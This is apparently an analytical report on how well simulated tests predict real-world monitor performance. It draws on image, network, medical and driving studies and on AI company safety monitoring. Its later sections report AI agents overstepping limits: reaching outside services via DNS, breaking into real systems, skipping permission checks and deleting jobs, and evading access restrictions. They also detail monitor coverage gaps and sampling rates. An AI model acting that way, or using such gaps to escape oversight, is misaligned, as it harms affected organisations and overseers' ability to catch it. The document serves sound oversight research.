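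After restoring access, Anthropic proposed a scale that would grade jailbreaks on how much they add to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The scale would preserve information that a count of universal jailbreaks omits. Its results would also depend on the date, since a jailbreak loses its importance once other public tools can do the same thing. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This can't be compared directly with the earlier finding of no universal jailbreak, because the standards differ.

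Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, to reduce the chance of letting a harmful one through. SecurityWeek reports that at most 5% of early sessions triggered a switch to the weaker model. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers flagged, because a session can contain many queries and the new classifiers cover more subjects. A campaign's result applies only to the classifier threshold it tested. Anthropic has since changed the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, so attack results from before that change may no longer hold.

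## The same system under simulated and real shifts

Red-team and production results often come from different monitor versions, thresholds or attackers, so it is hard to tell how much of a mismatch between them is due to the simulation. A cleaner test exposes the same system to both a simulated shift and a real one. Such comparisons are rare for language model monitors, but researchers in image recognition, network security, medicine and self-driving cars have made several. Some compare a monitor's alarms under the two shifts, while others compare only the performance of the system that a monitor would watch.

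### Image classifiers

The largest comparison covers image classifiers, because researchers can download hundreds of trained ones and test them on the same pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts altered photographs with noise, blur, artificial fog or tiny changes computed to cause mistakes. The natural shifts used unaltered pictures from other sources. One source was ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that another team gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection process.

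More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test, which can make almost any simulation look predictive. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary models. It gives the accuracy to expect on shifted images from a model with a given accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

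Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models that score 80% and 90% on the standard test reach 69% and 81% on the shifted test, the first model has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second has −5, although the second is more accurate on both tests.

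By this measure, the synthetic tests were poor predictors of robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, and of −0.05 with effective robustness to computed attacks. No single synthetic shift consistently predicted robustness to the natural shifts, but models that resisted attacks tended to give steadier answers across neighbouring video frames, and models that coped with blur or changed brightness tended to do better on newly collected datasets. The second link may not be causal, because training on blurred or brightened images did not make models much more robust on the new datasets.

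Ranking the models by accuracy was far easier and needed no simulation. Among ordinary models, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. But accuracy was lower on ImageNetV2. Even a model trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points, where the curve predicted a loss of 8.6. A developer could therefore have used the standard test to pick the better of two ordinary classifiers, but not to estimate how many mistakes to expect.

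Effective robustness can also mislead a developer who looks at no other measure. Training on computed attacks gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. Yet ResNet-50 networks (a common design) with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without it. They lost less accuracy under the shift than expected for models of their accuracy, but the training had already made them less accurate before the shift.

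ImageNet-A, another of the natural collections, contains only real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on them, but stronger models gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for every point they gained on the standard test. Similarly, attacks reused from an earlier red-team campaign can make a new monitor look better than it is.

### Which corruptions to simulate

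Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argued that synthetic tests predict robustness to natural shifts poorly partly because their corruptions overlap too much. Two corruptions overlap if training a model on one also makes it robust to the other, as often happens with different kinds of noise. Laugros and colleagues measured the overlap between 40 corruptions and sorted them into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions and compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on each selection and on five natural datasets.

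The correlation between synthetic and natural losses was higher when the corruptions were more varied. It averaged 0.668 with six corruptions from only two categories, 0.716 with one from each of the six categories, and 0.748 with three from each. Two existing collections scored 0.702 and 0.650. The correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as some categories came to dominate the selection. These gains are moderate, and on ImageNetV2 the existing collections did better, with correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 compared with 0.785 for the best new selections. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception.

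Those ImageNetV2 figures are not directly comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, because Laugros and colleagues correlated raw losses of accuracy rather than effective robustness. If every model lay exactly on the expected curve in both tests, effective robustness would be zero for all of them, leaving nothing to correlate, but their raw losses could still correlate perfectly. Laugros and colleagues say that their models had comparable accuracy on ordinary images, which would limit the influence of general model quality on their results. But the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network with extra training data, so general quality may still explain part of the agreement.

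The more useful measure depends on the decision. A varied synthetic test gives some guidance on how accurate finished classifiers will be, which is what matters when choosing between them. But the synthetic tests were a poor guide to whether a particular defence helps beyond making the model generally better, which someone needs to know before deciding to add it.

The reply therefore weakens the original conclusion but does not overturn it. A result that Taori and colleagues added in their updated version does the same. Models trained with a mixture of artificial image changes had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Artificial changes can therefore help with some natural shifts, but a tester has to find out which ones. Text may be no easier, since Taori and colleagues cite similar work on language models that found limited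 transfer between artificial and natural changes to single words.

### Drift detectors on streams with known dates

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, ran the same detectors on two real data streams and three generated datasets. Earlier researchers had identified the date of the drift in each real stream. One stream records an Australian electricity market, which changed on 2 May 1997 when several regions began to trade with each other. The other records airline delays, which follow a different pattern at weekends. One of the generated datasets is made of plain numbers, and the other two imitate loan applications.

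The table shows three detectors that track a classifier's errors (ADWIN, DDM and HDDM_W) and one that needs no labels.

| Detector | Sudden drift in generated data | Electricity market | Airline delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Found every drift at once, no false alarms | Found the drift at once, no false alarms | Found the drift, but false alarms on one or both earlier days |
| DDM | Missed every drift | Found the drift at once, no false alarms with three of five classifiers | False alarms with every classifier |
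| HDDM_W | Found drift in the loan data almost at once, few false alarms with most classifiers | Found the drift, but false alarms in every earlier week | Found the drift with false alarms on both earlier days |
| PCA-kdq with Kulsinski distance | Missed some drifts, many false alarms | Found the drift at once, no false alarms | Found nothing |

A team that relied on the generated data would have chosen ADWIN, which also did well on the electricity market data. But it would have rejected DDM, which did equally well there with the right classifier, and might have kept HDDM_W, which would have raised an alarm every week. None of the detectors did well on the airline data.

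The generated data was also misleading about how class imbalance affects drift detection. When one class was twice as common as the other in the generated streams, ADWIN raised its alarm very late, typically after another 80% of the test batches had passed, and the detectors that need no labels missed many drifts. In the electricity data, one class was about six times as common, yet ADWIN detected the drift immediately. The airline data was more balanced than both, but detectors performed poorly on it. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues conclude that performance on controlled drift does not generalise to real data.

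Two real streams are too few to settle the matter, and each has only about two batches before the drift, so the share of false alarms could take almost no values other than 0, a half or 1. For the airline data, the detectors learned what was normal from one Monday and one Tuesday. An alarm on Wednesday counts as false, but Wednesday's flights may really have been different. The team suspects that the airline drift was gradual, because detectors that track errors also raised many false alarms on slow drift in the generated data. If so, one of the simulations did resemble the real stream, but a developer could not have known beforehand which one to trust.

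### More alarms with fewer errors

In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) added a drift monitor to four fake-speech detectors. For each recording, the monitor measures the Mahalanobis distance from the detector's internal activations to those for two groups of training recordings, genuine and fake. If the recording is far from both groups or close to both, the monitor sends it to a person for review. Otherwise it accepts the detector's output.

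The detectors use two designs, AASIST and MHFA, each trained once on a 2019 benchmark and once on a newer one, ASVspoof 5. Prokeš and colleagues tested all four detectors on fresh recordings from both benchmarks and on In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection. The table gives the percentage of recordings sent to review and each detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech.

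| Detector and training data | Review, 2019 | Review, ASVspoof 5 | Review, In-the-Wild | Error, 2019 | Error, ASVspoof 5 | Error, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, 2019 | 17.9 | 23.2 | 75.5 | 0.13 | 10.86 | 6.96 |
| MHFA, 2019 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 58.3 | 1.37 | 17.47 | 7.31 |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 99.7 | 78.0 | 90.7 | 7.84 | 3.60 | 8.60 |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 18.20 | 4.36 | 18.18 |

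Detectors trained under 2019 conditions made far more errors on the newer benchmark, ASVspoof 5, but the number of alerts hardly changed. On In-the-Wild, they made fewer errors than on ASVspoof 5, yet the monitor sent about three times as many recordings to review. A tester who used ASVspoof 5 to simulate a future shift would have overestimated the errors on In-the-Wild and greatly underestimated the alerts.

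Benchmark error rates sometimes predicted error rates on In-the-Wild. The two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 had almost the same error rates on the 2019 benchmark as on In-the-Wild (7.84% against 8.60%, and 18.20% against 18.18%). With only two detectors, this may be a coincidence, and the other pair's rates did not match. The ranking of the detectors was more dependable than their error rates, since AASIST made fewer errors than MHFA in every comparison.

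Genuine speech caused many of the alerts. Codecs and recording conditions vary widely in ASVspoof 5, and the genuine recordings in its test set differed from those in its training set. The monitor's thresholds kept 95% of each training group within its own region, but it still sent 78–81% of the ASVspoof 5 test recordings to review when the detector had trained on ASVspoof 5. The training recordings were evidently a poor sample of harmless traffic. Leong's text monitor also raised more false alarms when prompts were more varied, and recalibrating it on the new traffic brought them back down.

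The monitor was very good at preventing the worst outcome, accepting a fake as genuine without review. The AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5 would have accepted 59% of the fakes in the 2019 benchmark without the monitor, compared with 0.15% with it. But the monitor sent 99.7% of all recordings in that test to review, so sending every recording to review would have done about as well. The results for the 2019 AASIST detector on In-the-Wild are more useful, because the monitor let a quarter of the recordings skip review and the detector made few mistakes on those. All the tests ran offline, and nobody measured how accurate the human reviewers would be.

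### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

The same separation between alarms and errors appeared in a hospital study of a real change with a well-known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. A classifier checked each image for 14 findings. The drift monitors compared older and newer X-rays using a compressed representation of the images, the classifier's outputs, or both.

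For the real shift, Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. The monitor that used both images and outputs detected the first wave of COVID-19 and later its end, each with a delay. The classifier's AUC barely changed throughout, but this doesn't show that the classifier was safe to use on COVID-19 patients. The AUC was averaged over 14 findings that did not include COVID-19, so it did not measure how often the classifier missed the disease.

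The researchers simulated shifts by replacing between 5% and 50% of a sample with patients of one kind, such as men or people over 65. The AUC again barely changed in most cases, so the simulation correctly suggested that a team watching only average performance would miss a change in its patients. Larger changes were easier to detect, but sensitivity varied a lot between groups. The monitor detected the shift when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18–35, but needed 30% for inpatients or patients over 65. Inpatients were easier to detect than outpatients even though they made up 57% of the patients and outpatients 19%, which contradicts what Kore and colleagues first suspected, that rare groups are easier to detect.

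The simulation would have overstated how many images the monitor needed to detect the pandemic. Most of the simulated tests used samples of 4,000 images. With 500, the monitor never detected an increase in male patients, however large, but 500 were enough to detect the pandemic. COVID-19 added an unusual pattern in both lungs to the images, and public health rules kept many other patients away at the same time, while changing the share of men did neither. At this hospital system's average rate, collecting 4,000 usable images takes about a month and collecting 500 takes about four days, so the sample size affects how soon the monitor could raise an alarm.

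Kore and colleagues ran many statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they studied only one event, the pandemic, which was far larger than most changes that a hospital will face. The flat AUC raises the question of whether a shift that a monitor can detect also matters for the task or does any harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ask this question about X-ray monitors in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*

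### Artificial traffic that gave attacks away

In the cases so far, the simulation got the size or kind of the shift wrong. A simulation can also leave clues that make a monitor look better than it is. In 1999, the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a large test of intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for attacks. In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe a test bed that simulated a small government site and more than 200 attacks on it, of 58 types. Because the traffic was artificial, the data could be published without exposing real people's email and passwords, and many researchers used it for years afterwards.

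Mahoney and Chan (2003) exposed the problem in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* by building a detector that should not have worked. It checks one byte of each connection request and raises an alarm if that byte has a value that did not appear in the training data. The best version, which checked the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, performing about as well as the leading systems in the original competition.

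It worked because the artificial traffic was too regular. The attack-free weeks contained only 29 different outside addresses, whereas a real university server received requests from 24,924. Almost any new address in the test was therefore an attacker's, but on a real public website most new addresses belong to ordinary visitors. The attacks could also be distinguished by a counter in each packet that drops by one at every step of its journey. Many attack packets had a value one lower than normal traffic, probably because the attacks and the background traffic came from different machines.

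Mahoney and Chan kept the simulated attacks but mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from the university server to make the conditions more realistic. The one-byte detector that had caught 79 attacks now caught none. They also tested five serious detectors, four of which they had built themselves. The table shows the number of attacks caught at a fixed number of false alarms, and how many of those detections were legitimate, meaning that the clue behind the alarm could plausibly reveal the attack in a real network.

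| Detector | Caught, simulated traffic | Of these, legitimate | Caught, mixed traffic | Of these, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All five detectors lost more than half their detections, but their ranking did not change. Removing false clues explains only part of the losses, because legitimate detections also fell, from 159 to 82 in total. Real traffic contains more harmless oddities, such as misspelled commands and damaged packets. These cause false alarms, so each detector needs a higher threshold to stay within the permitted number.

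The order held because these detectors all relied on a mixture of good and bad clues. It did not hold for the one-byte detectors. The four that did best on simulated traffic caught between 64 and 79 attacks there, but between none and four on mixed traffic. The one that did best on mixed traffic caught seven attacks there and only 15 on simulated traffic. Whether a ranking holds therefore depends on how much each system relies on artefacts of the simulation. A developer can check this by running the same test on a deliberately simple monitor, such as one that sees only the length or source of each item. If that monitor scores well, the test is probably too easy. The success of Fomin's classifier in recognising which dataset a prompt came from was a similar warning sign.

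The mixed test still differs from real use. All the attacks and half the background traffic were simulated, and the real half came from one server. Mahoney and Chan treated the real traffic as harmless, although they found 33 suspicious web requests in it by hand. They also admit that their rules for a legitimate detection were somewhat subjective. Their proposed compromise still suits AI monitors well, as long as the monitor can't use some irrelevant detail to tell simulated data from real data.

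### A toy car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track with a simulation of both. They trained two versions of each of three neural networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) to steer by camera, one in the simulator and one on the physical track. Every version could drive 50 laps without leaving the road.

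The researchers then altered the camera images during driving. They applied 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths and, separately, computed attacks that pushed the car to one side. Each of the 642 runs was one lap. The table counts the runs in which the car left the road, even if it recovered.

| Network and type of test | Failures in the simulator | Failures on the physical track |
|---|---|---|
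| DAVE-2, corrupted images | 57 of 95 | 66 of 95 |
| Chauffeur, corrupted images | 63 of 95 | 68 of 95 |
| Epoch, corrupted images | 77 of 95 | 72 of 95 |
| DAVE-2, attacks | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur, attacks | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch, attacks | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

With corrupted images, the overall failure rates were close, at 69% in the simulator and 72% on the track. This is partly luck, because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Changes to brightness, contrast and colour caused failures in 60% of simulated runs and 84% of physical ones, while reduced image resolution caused failures in 33% of simulated runs and 22% of physical ones. Failures were also more severe on the track, where the car left the road for good in 191 runs, compared with 152 in the simulator. The networks ranked in the same order in both settings, but the gap between the best and the worst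 was 20 failures in the simulator and only 6 on the track.

Attacks were more effective in the simulator than in the real world. Stocco and colleagues suggest that an attack works best on clean artificial images, where every pixel is predictable, and that the noise of a real camera disrupts it. A team that tested only in the simulator would have overestimated the risk from attacks and underestimated the risk from lighting.

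The study measures the networks' uncertainty, a common signal for predicting failures, but doesn't test a separate alarm. Uncertainty was estimated by running each image through a network several times, with some of its connections randomly switched off, and comparing the outputs. It was higher on the physical car for all three networks, although the difference was negligible for DAVE-2 and large for Epoch. An uncertainty alarm with a threshold set in the simulator would probably go off more often on the road, even in normal driving. Steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the two settings, so the simulator reproduced the networks' steering in normal driving better than their uncertainty.

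Uncertainty measured in the simulator may still help a team choose which tests to repeat on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues took the tests that the simulated car passed and selected those with uncertainty above the median. They report that this halves the number of physical tests, but a cut at the median does that almost by definition, so the method's value depends on how few of the skipped tests would have failed on the physical car.

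These results come from a slow car on an empty track. The corruptions were artificial in both settings, so the physical runs tested artificial fog added to real camera images, not real fog. The two versions of each network were also trained on different images, which may explain some of the differences.

Little evidence of this kind exists yet for monitors on full-size cars. *MarMot* (2023) tested a failure monitor in a simulator and on a slow physical rover, and explains that collecting failures with a real car would be expensive and possibly unethical. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a collision monitor trained in simulation and says the monitor still needs validation on real driving data.

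### What carried over

In these comparisons, as in the replay forecasts for ChatGPT, simulations predicted absolute rates least reliably. "Direction" in the table means whether the simulation correctly predicted which changes make things better or worse.

| Systems | Simulated and real shift | Absolute rate | Direction | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 image classifiers | Altered photographs; newly collected ones | No | Partly: accuracy fell in both, but most defences that helped with altered images did not help with new ones | Weak for effective robustness; the standard test alone ranked ordinary models well |
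| 21 image classifiers | Varied selections of corruptions; five natural datasets | Not compared | Not compared | Moderate, with an average correlation of up to 0.75 |
| Drift detectors on streams | Generated drift; electricity and airline data | Only for ADWIN on electricity | No: unequal classes hurt in generated data but not in the electricity data | Partly: ADWIN was among the best in both, but DDM went from useless to excellent |
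| Fake-speech detectors and their monitor | Another benchmark; In-the-Wild | Errors matched for two of four detectors; alerts did not match for the two trained on 2019 data | Partly: errors rose in both, but for the 2019 detectors alerts rose sharply only on In-the-Wild | Yes, between two designs |
| Intrusion detectors | Artificial traffic; the same attacks in half-real traffic | No: detections fell by 55–83% | Not compared | Yes for five full systems, no for one-byte detectors |
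| Small self-driving cars | Simulator; physical track | Close overall, but not by type of corruption | Partly: the simulator overstated attacks and understated lighting problems | Yes, for three networks |
| Drift monitors for chest X-rays | Changed mix of patients; arrival of COVID-19 | No: the number of images needed was very different | Yes: alarms came without a fall in average performance | Not compared |

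## Monitors observed in use

Researchers could compare simulated and real shifts in image recognition and network security because they knew the correct label of nearly every item. Companies with a monitor in service rarely have such labels. They see what the monitor flags, but learn of a miss only if the harm becomes visible another way. Staff usually read the flags that look most serious, so it is also hard to determine what share of all flags are correct. Companies publish little of what they find, apart from figures that need no labels, such as the production refusal rates of Constitutional Classifiers.

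### Estimating misses from unflagged traffic

A company can estimate the miss rate by having people read a random sample of what the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts a month and flags 10,000. Reviewers read 500 random flagged transcripts and find 100 harmful ones, which suggests 2,000 among all the flags. They also read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts and find two harmful ones, which suggests 660 misses. The estimated miss rate is

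$$\frac{660}{2{,}000 + 660} \approx 25\%$$

This estimate is rough because it depends on only two harmful transcripts. Reviewers could have found two by chance if the monitor had missed anywhere from 80 to about 2,400, so the miss rate could be between 4% and 54%. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 harmful ones, the range would narrow to 17–34%.

Both samples have to be random. If reviewers read only the 500 highest-scoring flags, they would probably overestimate how many flags are correct and so underestimate the miss rate.

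Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for flaws in the company's training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An audit that treated the reviewers' decisions as correct would have underestimated the monitors' accuracy.

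An easier method is to collect harmful cases that were discovered in some other way and check how many of them the monitor had flagged. Such cases tend to be conspicuous, so a monitor may catch a larger share of them than of the harmful cases nobody notices.

### A hospital alarm for sepsis

Hospitals can measure how often a monitor misses a case much better, because a patient's illness usually shows up in the records whether or not an alarm sounded. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, supplies a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It built the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

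Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alarm threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

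Even that 12% overstates the alarm's value, since doctors had already begun treating many of these patients. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38 flagged stays, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. An AI company's monitor might similarly flag mostly attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

Epic replied that the researchers had analysed a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. Local tuning might well have helped. But the model would have missed more cases with a higher threshold, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

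Part of the gap may come from how each side measured performance. The AUC rose to 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range, when Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours instead of judging whole stays. A long stay gives a patient without sepsis more chances to produce one high score, much as long prompts gave some of the Gemini probes more chances to raise a false alarm.

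The timing of the data matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 at the same hospital with scores from the entire stay, but 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Later scores can reflect a doctor's suspicion, for example through an order for antibiotics, so including them partly tests whether the model can detect what the doctor already suspects.

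In October 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic was changing its sepsis model. The company recommended training it on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. These changes address problems that outside researchers had raised, but they don't show that the new version misses fewer patients.

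The pandemic then exposed such an alarm to a real shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been useful, since COVID-19 patients were very ill, but the count doesn't distinguish useful alerts from false ones. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 because too many were spurious. Tests on patients from 2013 to 2015 could not have predicted that number of alerts.

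### Tests and real cases at Anthropic

No AI company has published anything about a monitor in use that is as thorough as the sepsis study, but Anthropic came closest in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The update covers the monitors that check Anthropic employees' use of Claude after the fact. One monitor reads both the prompt and the model's output. The table shows how much of each kind of material it flagged. The later version of this monitor writes out its reasoning before it decides.

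| Material | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts from a staff red-team exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| A difficult public benchmark | 90% | 87% |
| The same benchmark after 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript | 68% | 63% |
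| All monitored internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version missed nothing in the synthetic transcripts, but it missed two of the seven real cases. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the share it catches runs from 29% to 96%. Still, a monitor that caught 95% of such cases would miss two or more out of seven only about 4% of the time, so the synthetic figure was probably too high.

The test results also conflict on whether the new version was an improvement. It caught more synthetic transcripts and one fewer real transcript, while flagging over three times as much traffic. A difference of one transcript is too small to show that it got worse, but no evidence from real cases yet supports the gain on synthetic transcripts.

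A second stage discards 95% of the first monitor's flags and summarises the most worrying of the rest for researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week from the whole system. Anthropic tested this stage by inserting the five red-team transcripts into a day's traffic, and four reached a researcher. If the first stage catches 5 of 7 real cases and the second passes on 4 of 5, about 57% of real cases would reach a researcher. This is only a rough illustration, since both samples are tiny and red-team transcripts may be easier to notice than real ones.

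The same weakness appeared in two real incidents, when Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on Anthropic's most serious risk scenarios. A test of the first stage alone would have counted both as successful detections. Anthropic regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how many real cases they remove.

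Coverage limits the monitors further. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's figures, the monitor that reads prompts and outputs checks 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the remainder. An agent's prompt normally includes its earlier steps, so a monitor can find a harmful action by checking any later call. If the action is visible in m calls and the monitor samples each with probability q, the chance of checking at least one is

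$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If an action appears in 20 calls and calls are sampled independently, the chance that at least one of them is sampled is 99.7% at a sampling rate of 25% but only 4% at 0.2%. At the lower rate, even a flawless monitor would miss 96% of such actions. Developers can calculate this miss rate before release without simulation if they know what traffic their agents will produce.

The blog describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitors. The employee's agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because the jobs were missing. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

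In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

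Jurkovic and colleagues based their judgement only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, took no new measurements, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitors miss, but it is a good reason to treat the published figures as more favourable than those a complete record would give.

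### A safeguard that was not running

In the largest known gap, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, produced around 133 million exchanges there during that period. The gap came from a setting meant for internal use, not from poor classification. The setting had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

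For those eleven months the miss rate on this traffic was effectively 100%, regardless of how well the classifiers had performed in red-team campaigns. The simplest way to catch such a fault is to send a harmless test prompt, one that should always trigger the classifier, through every live route and check that a flag appears. The prompt needs almost no realism, but the test has to run on the real production system.

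Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is fairly strong evidence against obvious, widespread misuse. It doesn't give a miss rate for Sonnet 5, because staff did not read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If Anthropic knew how many of the red-team conversations tried to get dangerous biological help, the share of those that Sonnet 5 flagged would estimate what fraction of such attacks it catches.

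### How long incidents went unnoticed

The fastest published detection comes from OpenAI. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. A tester who measured only the delay before the alarm would have missed most of the time the agent had to do damage.

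Other cases took months to detect. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how disclosures by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access by mistake. The company found three break-ins to real systems. The search overlooked some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in among them, dating from January. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company that failed to notice these incidents at the time can't be confident that it would notice worse ones. The objection is fair for evaluations, which Anthropic says it generally reviewed only by sample and after the fact, but weaker for the internal coding work that the company monitored more closely.

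Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and the company judged the impact minimal. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

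Published delays probably understate how long incidents go undetected. A list compiled in October can include a case from January that took seven months to find, but not one from September that will take just as long. It also omits cases that nobody ever finds. Rein also warns that future agents may tamper with the records investigators rely on.

Incident reports prove that a failure can happen and often show how long it lasted, but they seldom give a usable rate. Three break-ins among 141,000 transcripts would be a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which would make the rate one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts came from settings where a break-in was much less likely, so the second figure is a poor estimate of the risk in a test that is accidentally connected to the internet. All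 four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner.

Rates from live monitoring can make misbehavior seem rarer than it is. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's system card, puts the rate of getting around restrictions below 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output, and a long task can contain a thousand of them, so a rate just under 0.01% could mean nearly one case in every ten such tasks. The figure also excludes any cases the monitor missed.

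A rate can be calculated when every run is recorded, including the uneventful ones. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%). This rate describes one model's behaviour on one exercise, not the performance of any monitor.
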